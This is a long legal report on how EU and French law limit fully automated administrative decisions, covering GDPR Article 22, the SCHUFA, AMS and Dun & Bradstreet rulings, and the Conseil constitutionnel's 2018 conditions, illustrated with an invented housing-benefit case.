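# Legal limits on fully automated public decisions, and whether they could become a guarantee against regression

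## What counts as a fully automated public decision?

A fully automated public decision is one that takes effect without a person having examined the individual case. For example, a tax assessment is fully automated if nobody at the tax office reads it before it is sent out. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), a survey of that country's administrative law, dates the first automation of routine mass procedures in German finance, social and personnel administration to the 1960s. In Spain, a single government centre has handled more than twenty million speeding reports automatically, according to *Actuación automatizada, robotizada e inteligente* (Cerrillo Martínez, 2026).

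European law limits how far authorities may automate decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, forbids fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, with exceptions. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, accepted automated administrative decisions in 2018, subject to conditions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, many of which public bodies use. Legislatures can undo most of these limits. Whether they could turn the limits into a guarantee against such reversals is a harder question, and answering it requires defining some terms first.

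This report covers individual administrative decisions, in which a public authority settles the rights or duties of a named person, such as by granting a benefit or setting a tax. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that German scholars sometimes cite the traffic light as a fully automated administrative act. It may well be one, but it falls outside the subject because it applies to everyone at the junction.

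### One tenant, four procedures

In an invented example, a tenant receives housing benefit, which under the statute ends when income averages more than €1,500 a month over a quarter. The agency's software compares the income the tenant declared with the wage records that employers file. The tenant earns €1,400 a month, but the employer paid December's wages late, in January, so the January record shows €2,800. The software therefore calculates a total of €5,600 for the quarter, or an average of €1,867 a month, which is over the limit.

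The agency could have organised what happens next in four ways.

1. Software alone. The program withdraws the benefit overnight and sends a letter. Nobody at the agency opens the file, and the tenant has nobody to ask.
2. Review on request. The program withdraws the benefit and sends the letter, but the tenant can ask a caseworker to go through the decision again.
3. Signed recommendation. The program puts "withdraw" next to the tenant's name in an official's queue. Nothing happens until the official approves.
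4. Unaided official. An official gets the records, does the comparison and decides.

A decision is fully automated if software makes it alone, even if a person will review it on request. The review may be excellent, but it begins only after the benefit has stopped, and only if the tenant understands the letter and asks. A decision that an official makes without software is clearly not fully automated. The definitions are harder to apply when software scores, ranks or recommends and an official formally decides by signing the recommendation, which lawyers call decision support.

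Spain's 2015 public-sector statute defines automated acts as those carried out entirely by electronic means, with no public employee directly intervening. Read literally, the definition would no longer cover the tenant's case if an official clicked once. The GDPR test is harder to avoid. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) explains that European data protection authorities treat a decision as "solely" automated when it lacks meaningful human involvement, which national regulators and courts assess by looking at training, reporting lines and chains of approval. To be meaningfully involved, an official needs the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. An official who opens the payslips and notices December's wages is making the decision, while one who clears a long queue of recommendations before lunch probably isn't. How often the latter happens is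 an empirical question.

This practical test protects the tenant better. The EU's Court of Justice applied a similar test in 2023, when it treated a private credit score as the decision itself because banks relied on it so heavily. But Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite a commentator who objects that a person's presence is an objective fact, while the machine's influence on that person may be hard to demonstrate, which weakens legal protection. The objection seems right about proof, but it is less convincing as a defence of the older test, because an agency can satisfy that test by having someone approve the machine's output without examining it.

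Software can also shape a case without recommending an outcome, for example by picking which tenants an official should investigate. Between 2015 and 2020 the UK Home Office ran a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials then scrutinised some applicants more closely than others. When two organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Palmiotto argues that most real examples of automation in migration offices are tools like this, which split up the work of deciding without replacing the official, and that Article 22 largely doesn't cover them. In *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), France's ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, raises a similar doubt about the risk scores that family benefit offices give claimants and use in fraud checks.

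### Rules people write and rules drawn from data

The tenant's program might apply a fixed rule that adds up three months, divides by three and compares the result with 1,500, with every instruction written by a person. Or it might be a learning system. Developers would then supply past cases, such as ten years of benefit files with the wrongly paid ones marked, and a training procedure would extract the patterns associated with wrong payment. The output for the tenant would be a probability rather than a sum.

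A fully automated decision usually comes from a conventional program that follows fixed rules, though people often confuse automation with AI. Huergo Lora's *Informe nacional de España*, a national report on Spain, separates the two in a table that sorts systems by whether they follow fixed rules or learn, and by whether an official is in charge. Fixed-rule systems with an official in charge are ordinary case-management software, and those without one are "robots" that issue decisions. Learning systems with an official in charge include those that predict where to send inspectors. For learning systems that issue decisions on their own, the table's entry is "not applicable (for now)".

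The law treats the two kinds differently mostly because fixed rules are easier to check. Huergo Lora argues that the tenant or a judge can compare a fixed rule's result with the statute and redo the calculation by hand without seeing the code. But when software draws lots, or allocates posts among a large number of staff at once, no single applicant can reproduce the outcome, and someone has to inspect the program itself. A learned pattern appears in no statute, so there is no written rule from which to redo the calculation. The Défenseur des droits adds that even the designers of learning systems can no longer follow the logic behind the results. According to a note attached to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, agencies should therefore not decide individual cases with algorithms they no longer control and cannot explain, including deep learning.

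French constitutional law uses a narrower category, self-learning algorithms, which can revise the rules they apply without a person approving the change. Since 2018, no French authority may use one as the sole basis for an individual administrative decision. The court's wording does not obviously cover a model that the agency trained once, tested and froze, because that model learned from data but does not change its own rules in use. The AI Act instead covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, so a program that only averages three months' wages largely falls outside it, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies whatever the technique.

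Fixed rules can still cause harm. The mistake about December's wages comes from a fixed rule, so it will recur in every file where an employer paid late.

### Bound decisions and discretion

Huergo Lora describes strictly bound decisions as those where the legal rules are detailed enough to leave a single correct solution, and authorities automate these most readily. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose between several lawful outcomes. If an average above €1,500 ends the benefit, the agency has no choice to make. A clause allowing it to keep paying in cases of hardship would give it discretion, and someone would have to weigh this tenant's hardship.

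German federal law turns the distinction into a test. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (room to judge for itself whether a vague condition holds). Even without such room, a decision may be hard to automate. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer point to phrases such as "prevailing public interest", which lead to one correct answer that a court can fully review but a conventional program still cannot compute. The tenant's case contains such a phrase, "for the quarter", which leaves unclear whether a December wage that arrives in January counts as income for that period. A court would settle on one reading, but the programmer has already chosen one, perhaps without noticing that it was a question of law.

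Discretion can also disappear when the facts leave only one lawful choice. On one view in the German literature, automation may then be lawful after all.

Human judgment can also move to an earlier stage. Sciences Po Bordeaux, a French university institute, scores applicants with its own formula, which measures how far a pupil's marks are from the class average and favours pupils on grants and pupils from schools in an outreach programme. According to the Défenseur des droits, pupils from the outreach programme made up 19% of those the formula rated admissible in 2023. Under the ministry's standard tool, they would have made up 3%. The choice between these outcomes is political, and people made it when they wrote the formula, before any application arrived.

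### What the tenant can ask for

The tenant could want four different things from the agency, and the law grants them separately. Together they make up the human decision rights.

The strongest right is to have a person decide, so that no benefit is withdrawn until an official has examined the file. A weaker right is to have a person step in while the procedure is still running. The German income tax return, for example, has a section where the taxpayer can ask for an official, which takes the case out of automated processing. A third right, to have a person review the outcome, applies only after payments have stopped. The last is the right to be told how the agency used a machine.

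European law mixes these. Palmiotto explains that where the GDPR allows an automated decision, the person affected can obtain human intervention, put forward a view and contest the result. That intervention may mean stepping in or reviewing the decision. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision, which can apply even when an official made the decision.

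The other three depend on information, even though it looks like the least of the four. Huergo Lora observes that the Spanish decree on electronic administration does not require a decision to mention that a program produced it. The Défenseur des droits receives few complaints about algorithms, and attributes this to people contesting the result rather than the process behind it, which they cannot see. A tenant who believes that an official worked out the €1,867 has little reason to ask for an official to get involved.

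### Who can change the rules

How safe these rights are depends on the rank of the law that grants them. National constitutions are the hardest to change. Germany requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers. France normally requires both chambers to agree on a text, followed by approval in a referendum or by three-fifths of the two chambers sitting together. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has the same legal value as the EU treaties, so changing it in effect requires the consent of every member state. EU regulations, such as the GDPR and the AI Act, apply directly in each country and override conflicting national statutes, but the European Parliament and the national governments in the Council can amend them by majority once the Commission proposes it. An ordinary parliamentary majority can change a national statute, and an agency can rewrite its own guidance at any time.

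The French conditions arose after a group of senators asked the Conseil constitutionnel in May 2018 to review whether a new data protection statute complied with the constitution. The court responded with its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*.

Important rules on automated decisions do not always have a high legal rank. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, argue that the GDPR implements constitutional principles but has no formal constitutional status. Spain's 2021 Charter of Digital Rights favours reserving discretionary decisions for people, but Cerrillo Martínez states that it is non-binding soft law. The decision to automate can also be made at a low level. In Germany the legislature must permit automation, while in Spain's central government the head of the competent body can order it in a resolution published on an official website. However, Huergo Lora is wary of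 writing any rules on AI into constitutions, because this risks locking in very abstract rules with minimal content.

### Minimum standards, floors and non-regression

Suppose a statute sets a minimum standard by entitling a tenant to a caseworker's review within fourteen days. If parliament changes the limit to sixty days a year later, the tenant is worse off even though agencies still comply with the law. France has done something similar on a larger scale. A 1978 statute banned fully automated individual decisions in public administration. In 2018, parliament kept the ban in principle but added exceptions that the Défenseur des droits considers wide.

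A floor is a minimum of human authority over public decisions that ordinary legislation or practice may not go below. It has to bind parliament as well as the agency, so an ordinary statute cannot create one.

A non-regression rule forbids lowering a level of legal protection once the law has reached it, or allows this only on stated conditions. Applying the rule requires a reference level against which to compare the later change. If the reference level is fourteen days, then sixty is a regression, whatever one thinks of sixty days in itself. If the law instead sets a floor of thirty days and parliament goes from fourteen to thirty, the change respects the floor, but the tenant still loses sixteen days. Only a non-regression rule would cover that loss. Such a rule can also entrench a poor level of protection, if that is where the law happened to stand on the reference date. And it needs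 to rank above ordinary statutes, because otherwise the next parliament can repeal it together with the right it protects.

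## What does Article 22 of the GDPR forbid public authorities to do?

Article 22 of the GDPR forbids public authorities and companies to decide about a person by automated processing alone if the decision has legal effects for that person or affects them about as seriously. It makes exceptions where a contract requires the decision, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Because legislatures can authorise their own agencies, the article mostly means that the state has to pass a law before it automates such decisions.

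### The three conditions

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. The ban applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly. It relied on recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles. Under that recital, a decision "may include a measure", and one example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Ending a tenant's housing benefit is a decision on any reading, and it has a legal effect because the tenant loses a right to payment. The "similarly significant" alternative matters more for acts that do not change someone's legal position, such as placing a jobseeker in a group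 that gets less help.

The Article 29 Working Party (WP29), then the joint body of European regulators, interpreted "solely" in guidelines issued in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, a decision is solely automated unless a human is meaningfully involved. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), repeats the guidelines' example of token human involvement, in which an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result.

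It is less clear whether Article 22 covers adding up three months of wages. The program can be a simple set of if-then rules, but the German lawyer Thomas Helbing, in his handbook *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, interprets the article as requiring the program to make at least a minimal assessment of the person.

That limit comes from Article 22's predecessor, Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which covered only processing meant to evaluate personal aspects, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Article 22 omits those words, but recital 71 keeps similar ones. The recital lists a person's economic situation as one such aspect, so a program that averages a tenant's income to determine whether the benefit should continue probably falls under the article even on the narrow reading.

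The 1995 rule had little practical effect. It was part of a directive, which member states had to write into national law, and their laws differed. The law firm Allen & Overy's note *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR* mentions that some countries had already implemented the rule in a way comparable to a ban. Court cases were rare. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), who study automated decisions in Austrian administration, cite a French judgment of 1998 and a German one of 2014 as examples. The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and applies directly. It kept the exceptions for contracts and authorising laws, added one for consent, and introduced an express right to obtain human intervention.

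### A ban, or a right to object

Article 22, in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, gives people "the right not to be subject to" an automated decision. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this lets an authority automate until somebody objects or forbids it to automate unless an exception applies.

Suppose the housing agency withdraws 10,000 benefits overnight and 200 tenants object. On the first reading, the agency must give those 200 tenants a human decision, and the other 9,800 withdrawals stand. On the second, all 10,000 withdrawals are unlawful unless a statute allows them.

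The wording favours the first reading, as does a comparison with the EU's data protection directive for the police. That directive, adopted on the same day, requires member states to prohibit such decisions, so the legislature evidently knew how to write a ban. In its comments on the WP29's draft guidelines, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2017), a think tank, argued for a right that people must invoke. A lawyer quoted in *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision making*, a report by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said the UK regulator had also described the article as a right that people may exercise.

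The WP29 nevertheless treated the article as a prohibition, which makes better sense of the exceptions. Someone who has consented to an automated decision can still obtain human intervention. If the main rule gave people only that same right, the exceptions would change almost nothing. Scholars continued to disagree, and Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) wrote in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that the choice of reading had far-reaching consequences for the people affected and for the companies and authorities using such systems.

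The CJEU settled the matter in 2023, holding that Article 22 lays down "a prohibition in principle" that nobody has to invoke individually. Tenants who don't know that software decided their case are therefore also protected, at least in law. Regulators can also act without a complaint. Austria's data protection authority did so in 2020, when it opened its own investigation and forbade the public employment service to score jobseekers. However, the court was interpreting the current wording, which the Commission has since proposed to rewrite.

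### When a score counts as the decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after a private company called SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score for her. Such scores predict whether a person will repay, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. The company told her the score and, in broad terms, how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court.

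The CJEU held that producing a score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. The CJEU reasoned that if scoring counted only as preparation, the scoring company would escape Article 22 because it does not make the final decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally does not know how the company produced it. Because the CJEU treated the scoring, in which no person takes part, as the decision, it did not have to ask how much thought a bank employee gives to each file.

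A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, noted that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The threshold is also imprecise. The CJEU referred in one place to drawing strongly on a score and in another to the score's "determining role", and in the case before it a low score almost always led to a refusal. A score that settles 70% of cases might meet one description but not another.

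A score used by a public agency can fall under Article 22 even when an official makes the final decision. Suppose the housing agency gets fraud scores from a central government unit and nearly always stops payment when the score is high. The unit is then making automated decisions about tenants it has never dealt with, and needs legal authorisation to do so.

SCHUFA involved three parties, which left some doubt about authorities that score people themselves. Two weeks later, Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, applied the judgment to one such authority, the public employment service (AMS). AMS had developed a model that estimated each jobseeker's chances of finding work from data such as age group, gender, education, health impairments and care duties, and then sorted people into three groups. According to Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, the model deducted points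 for being a woman. From January 2021, advisers were to use the result as the starting point for a conversation and decide the final grouping themselves.

A lower court had found this sufficient, pointing to the service's guidelines and training. The regulator worried that advisers with less time for each client would routinely adopt the score, but the lower court considered that a separate issue. In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment, reasoning that the distinction between the score and the adviser's decision might be purely formal. Even if training showed that advisers did not rely on the score alone, the score could still ultimately determine the grouping.

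The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back because the lower court had made no findings on what else advisers would consider, or how much weight they would give it. It did not rule that the AMS score was an automated decision, although Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco read the ruling that way. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025), a summary by an EU agency, reports that the lower court ruled for the AMS on 1 September 2025 and confirmed that advisers had kept full authority to decide. After five years of litigation, the AMS won on roughly the argument it had started with. It gained little, because it had already had to delete the data and the project was over, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reported.

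Article 22 is harder to apply to scores that only determine whom an official examines. The Home Office defended the UK visa tool described by Palmiotto as a way to allocate applications, which resembles the "preparatory act" argument that the CJEU rejected. But if officials look closely at the applications marked as risky and grant many of them, the score does not determine the outcome in the way a SCHUFA score does. Article 22 would then apply only if the extra scrutiny were itself a significant effect. One visit from a benefits inspector who finds nothing probably isn't, but the case is stronger for a tenant whom the software picks every year.

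### The exception for authorising laws

Public authorities can rarely rely on the exceptions for contract and consent. Housing benefit does not normally rest on a contract, and someone who needs the money for rent is hardly free to withhold consent. Neither exception was at issue in the AMS case. This leaves Article 22(2)(b), under which EU or national law may authorise automated decisions if that law also lays down "suitable measures" to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. Recital 71 mentions laws for monitoring fraud and tax evasion. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco cite Germany's section 35a and the French data protection statute as examples of national rules made under this exception.

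A law authorising automated decisions has to be fairly specific, so an agency cannot rely on its general mandate. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that the AMS's statute described its task clearly enough to let it process jobseekers' data, including health data. But the statute had no provision permitting automated decisions, which the AMS would need if its processing amounted to a decision.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof noted that the authorising text need not be an act of parliament, as long as it is clear and precise and people can foresee how it will apply. Government regulations could therefore qualify. It is unclear how much lower the text could rank, for example whether a resolution by the head of an agency could be enough without a statute behind it.

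The rest of the GDPR still applies when a law authorises automated decisions. The CJEU requires these decisions to respect the regulation's general principles, including that personal data must be accurate. This would not necessarily help the tenant with the late wages, because the January record of €2,800 is accurate and the mistake lies in how the program applies the statute.

Article 22(4) adds a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as data about health. An automated decision may use such data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law permits this for reasons of substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards are required in both cases. If the housing statute let the agency keep paying seriously ill tenants, software could not apply that clause unless these conditions were met.

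### Must an authorising law provide for a human?

The safeguards Article 22 requires depend on which exception applies. Where a decision rests on contract or consent, paragraph 3 guarantees "at least the right to obtain human intervention", to put forward a view and to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, paragraph 2(b) requires that law to include "suitable measures" but does not specify any. On this wording alone, a parliament could allow the housing agency to withdraw benefits automatically, with yearly software audits and a hotline that reads out the calculation as the only safeguards. Tenants would have no right to reach anyone able to change the result. The Irish Data Protection Commission's public guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, is compatible with this reading, since it lists human intervention as something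 the safeguards "may include".

Recital 71 supports the opposite reading, because it calls for safeguards "in any case", including human intervention, and makes no exception for authorising laws. But recitals help courts interpret a regulation and create no duties of their own. For instance, the same recital says that automated measures should not concern children, and Article 22 contains no such rule. On the text alone, the argument from paragraph 3 seems stronger, because the legislature set a minimum for two of the three exceptions and presumably left it out of the third on purpose.

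The CJEU nevertheless followed the recital in SCHUFA, stating that an authorising law must provide at least the right to obtain human intervention, to put forward a view and to challenge the decision. The law must also require sound statistical methods and steps to minimise errors and prevent discrimination. A law that gave no right to human intervention would now be hard to defend.

Still, the requirement has limited legal support. The case concerned a private credit agency. The court did not need the point to answer the question before it and did not repeat it in its formal ruling. When the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set out what an Austrian authorising law would have to contain, it cited passages before and after the one about human intervention, but not that one.

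Even when the requirement applies in full, it only gives the tenant a right to ask for human intervention, which may come after the software has decided. National law can also restrict the rights in Article 22 under Article 23, provided the restriction serves one of several listed aims, is necessary and proportionate, and respects the essence of fundamental rights.

### What the agency has to explain

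The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns the right to be told how a machine was used, on which the other human decision rights depend. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian regulator ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency challenged the order and lost in 2019, but gave CK no further information. The city of Vienna, the enforcement authority, refused to enforce the ruling. The information CK did have showed that her credit standing was very good, contradicting the rating the operator had acted on.

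The CJEU held that the right of access to personal data in Article 15 of the GDPR includes a genuine right to an explanation. The agency must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, and it cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted CK to receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a year's worth of scores from the same calculation so that she could check her own. The CJEU thought that neither a bare formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

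This kind of explanation would work well for the tenant. The agency could write that the benefit would have continued if the January entry had been €1,700 or less, because the average would then have stayed within €1,500. A tenant who knows that half of the €2,800 was December's pay would see the mistake at once.

When an agency buys its software, the supplier may regard the workings as a trade secret. The CJEU held that whoever is responsible for the processing must then give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides case by case how much the person affected may see. It rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. So an agency cannot refuse the tenant's request simply by citing its contract with the supplier.

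In Austria, however, the right to an explanation depends on first showing that there was an automated decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned a ruling against another credit agency in June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a customer's score in 2019 and could automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments if the score was poor. The lower court had treated that possibility as enough, without establishing that the company had made any particular decision about this customer. The requirement is awkward for people, who may need the explanation to find out whether software decided their case.

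### Companies, impersonal data and the police

The GDPR protects only natural persons, so it covers a self-employed baker but not a bakery that is a limited company. A tax office could therefore reject the company's return automatically without infringing Article 22. The article also does not cover decisions that use no personal data, such as an automatic permit for a company's lorry to cross a bridge with a weight limit. Germany's section 35a is broader in this respect, because it applies to administrative acts whoever receives them.

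Police and prosecutors follow a separate rule when they process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Article 11 of Directive 2016/680, the Law Enforcement Directive, requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects or significantly affect a person, unless EU or national law authorises them. The *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) gives "solely automated" the same meaning in the directive and the GDPR, namely without meaningful human intervention. If the housing agency suspected the tenant of fraud and passed the file to prosecutors, Article 11 would generally cover the prosecutors' use of the data.

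The directive is clearer than the GDPR on safeguards, since it requires any authorising law to provide at least the right to obtain human intervention. Its text therefore gives suspects a right that benefit claimants have only through recital 71 of the GDPR and one passage in SCHUFA. But the directive is weaker in that member states have to put it into national law, while the GDPR applies directly.

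### The tenant's four procedures under Article 22

Article 22 does not apply when an official compares the records and decides without automated help, even if the records are digital. The tenant can ask to see the data but has no right to the explanation required in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, because there is no automated decision to explain.

If software alone withdraws the benefit, all three conditions are met, and the withdrawal is unlawful unless a law authorises it, whether or not the tenant complains. Even with such a law, this procedure would still be unlawful because it gives the tenant no one to contact. After SCHUFA, the law must let the tenant reach a person.

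Review on request also needs an authorising law, because the original decision is still automated. Article 22 permits this procedure once parliament has passed a suitable law. It does not oblige the agency to keep paying while the tenant waits for the review.

The signed recommendation is the most difficult of the four. If officials approve nearly every "withdraw", the recommendation is probably the decision under SCHUFA. But the approval rate is a poor measure where the statute leaves only one correct answer. If the program gets 98 files out of 100 right, a careful official will approve 98 of them, and one who never opens a file will approve all 100. The two officials differ only on the files the program got wrong, such as this tenant's. To tell them apart, a court would need evidence of what else the officials look at and how they use the result, which the Verwaltungsgerichtshof found missing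 in the AMS case. The agency holds most of that evidence, such as logs of how long each file stayed open. The GDPR requires whoever is responsible for the processing to be able to demonstrate compliance with its principles, which gives a court some reason to hold missing logs against the agency.

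## On what conditions does France allow automated administrative decisions?

A French authority may decide an individual case by algorithm alone if it tells the person so, explains the algorithm on request, reconsiders the case on appeal without relying on the algorithm alone, uses no sensitive data and stays in control of the system. Parliament set these conditions in 2018, and the Conseil constitutionnel relied on them when it upheld the statute that June. The Conseil did not say which conditions the Constitution requires, so it is unclear how many of them Parliament could repeal.

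### From the 1978 ban to the 2018 exception

According to the Défenseur des droits, the Senate's law committee wanted the 1978 ban on fully automated decisions to keep computers from replacing traditional ways of judging people in cases that called for nuance. The wording in force just before 2018 prohibited decisions with legal effects for a person if they were based solely on automated processing meant to define the person's profile or evaluate aspects of their personality. Read literally, this hardly covers a program that averages three months' wages. Yet the government called the ban absolute when it proposed to relax it, and by then the tax office had been calculating income tax by algorithm for decades.

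The ban did apply to one large system. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), an official commentary on a later ruling, describes Admission post-bac (APB), which assigned school-leavers to university places from 2011. For courses that could not select their students, a national algorithm ranked applicants by education district, order of preference and family situation, then drew lots among those still tied. The universities had no control over the resulting offers. Applicants who complained got a standard letter about the number of applications that did not mention the algorithm. In August 2017 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, gave the ministry formal notice that full automation breached the 1978 statute.

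In March 2018, Parliament replaced APB with Parcoursup, under which university committees examine the applications. Later that year, while adapting French law to the GDPR, it added the exception for individual administrative decisions. The government argued that people did not always need human intervention to protect their rights, especially where precise rules governed large numbers of decisions. Its two examples were calculating taxes and fighting fraud.

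Members of parliament shaped the conditions as the bill went through. *Amendement n° CL237* (Forteza, 2018), by the bill's rapporteur in the lower house, added the duty to be able to explain to people, in detail, how the system had handled their case. The Senate then tried to replace people's right to obtain the rules of the algorithm used on them with general information about changes to those rules. *Amendement n° CL81* (Forteza, 2018) deleted the Senate's provision in April, within three months of the first amendment.

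### The senators' challenge

The senators who referred the statute to the court, led by Bruno Retailleau, argued that an authority deciding by algorithm alone gives up its power to assess individual situations (paragraph 66 of decision 2018-765 DC). They said this breached Article 16 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which still has constitutional force and requires society to guarantee rights, and Article 21 of the Constitution, which gives the prime minister the power to make regulations.

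Self-learning algorithms were their best example. If a system revises its own rules, the authority cannot know which rules it has applied, and nobody can publish them in advance. In effect, the software is then making regulations in the authority's place.

In paragraph 69 the Conseil constitutionnel replied that the statute only lets an authority assess a person's situation with rules and criteria the authority has defined in advance. The court reasoned that the statute does not delegate the power to make regulations, because it does not allow decisions without a legal basis or rules other than those of the law in force. This is a good answer for the €1,500 limit in the tenant's case, which the housing statute sets, but a weaker one for the phrase "for the quarter", which a programmer had to interpret. The senators had also complained that nothing guaranteed that the programmed rules would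 match the law. The court was right that the statute does not authorise unlawful rules, but its reply doesn't help anyone find such rules in a program.

### The conditions in the 2018 decision

The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm, and must give the person the algorithm's main characteristics on request (paragraph 70). Both duties come from a 2016 statute and now stand in the French code on relations between the public and the administration. Under the code, the authority has to disclose:

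- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- which data it processed, and their sources
- which parameters it applied to the person, with any weights
- which operations it carried out

The tenant would learn that the program took €2,800 for January from the employer's records, added the figures for the other two months and divided the total by three. These duties also apply when a program only helps an official decide. All but the smallest authorities must also publish online the rules of the main algorithms they use for individual decisions.

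The code lets authorities withhold information if disclosure would harm, for example, national defence, public safety or the detection of offences. The court concluded that if such a reason prevents an authority from disclosing how an algorithm works, the authority may not base an individual decision on that algorithm alone (paragraph 70). This restricts one of the two uses the government had in mind. An agency may have good reason to keep a fraud score secret so that claimants cannot manipulate it, but an official must then make the decision.

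The person must also be able to appeal to the administration, which then has to decide without relying exclusively on the algorithm (paragraph 70). This is the only condition that requires an official to consider the individual case, and it applies only if someone appeals the decision. The wording doesn't specify how much the official must add to the algorithm's work. An official who only repeats the calculation, dividing €5,600 by three, will get the same €1,867, so the tenant needs one who checks the payslips.

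If the dispute goes to court, the judge reviews the decision and can require the authority to disclose the algorithm's characteristics (paragraph 70).

An authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that processes sensitive data (paragraph 70). These are data revealing someone's supposed racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or union membership, as well as genetic, biometric and health data and data on sex life or sexual orientation. The rule is stricter than Article 22(4) of the GDPR because it allows no exception for consent or substantial public interest. However, it does not fully protect against discrimination. The Défenseur des droits points out that sex, family situation and economic vulnerability are protected grounds in discrimination law but do not count as sensitive data. A program could therefore give single parents lower scores without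 breaching this condition.

Finally, the authority must master the system and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the system to them (paragraph 71). The court inferred from this that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules "without the control and validation" of whoever is responsible for it. An authority could thus use such an algorithm if it approved each revision. The duty to explain may also rule out some models that stay fixed after training, since an agency that cannot explain why such a model gave a particular tenant a high score would seem to fail the condition.

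### University admissions and tax data

The court returned to algorithms in 2020, in a case about Parcoursup. A students' union, UNEF, had asked the universities of La Réunion and Corsica for the algorithms and source code they used to sort applications, and both had refused. A special provision of the education code exempted them from the general disclosure duties, as long as applicants could ask afterwards for the criteria used and the academic reasons for the decision. The provision gave other people no right to information. UNEF challenged it during its lawsuits, as French law allows for statutes already in force.

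In decision 2020-834 QPC the court recognised a constitutional right of access to administrative documents. It derived the right from Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration, under which society may call public officials to account. Parliament may limit the right in the general interest if the limits are proportionate, and the court accepted the confidentiality of the committees' deliberations as a sufficient reason. It took into account that universities need not use an algorithm and cannot base a decision on one alone, because the committee and then the head of the institution must assess each application on its merits (paragraph 14).

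The court nevertheless found that permanent secrecy towards everyone except the applicants went too far. It upheld the provision only on the condition that each institution publishes its criteria after admissions end and states how far it used algorithms (paragraph 17), a condition lawyers call a reservation of interpretation.

Decision 2019-796 DC concerned software that collects public content from the internet to detect tax fraud. According to the Défenseur des droits, the court found that this involved no fully automated decision, because officials have to corroborate and add to the results, and so assess the person's situation themselves. In both cases the court inferred human involvement from the procedure set out in the statute, as is normal when a court reviews a statute in the abstract. Neither ruling is therefore evidence of how carefully officials look at the files.

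### Which conditions does the Constitution require?

On one reading, the court in 2018 merely described safeguards that the statute happened to contain. The wording of the decision supports this. The court took the duty to disclose from an article of the code (paragraph 70) and derived the limit on self-learning algorithms from the statutory duty of mastery (paragraph 71). It then concluded that the legislature "defined appropriate safeguards" (paragraph 72). Its formal ruling declared the exception constitutional without reservation, whereas in 2020 the court attached a reservation when it thought the Constitution required something that the statute did not clearly provide. If this reading is right, Parliament could remove the limit on self-learning algorithms by repealing the duty of mastery.

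On the other reading, the exception is constitutional only because of the safeguards. The court listed them and then wrote that the complaints under Articles 16 and 21 must "therefore" fail. The Défenseur des droits understands the decision this way. The court's own staff apparently does too, since the 2020 commentary by the Conseil constitutionnel includes the right to know an algorithm's characteristics among the safeguards that justified rejecting the complaints.

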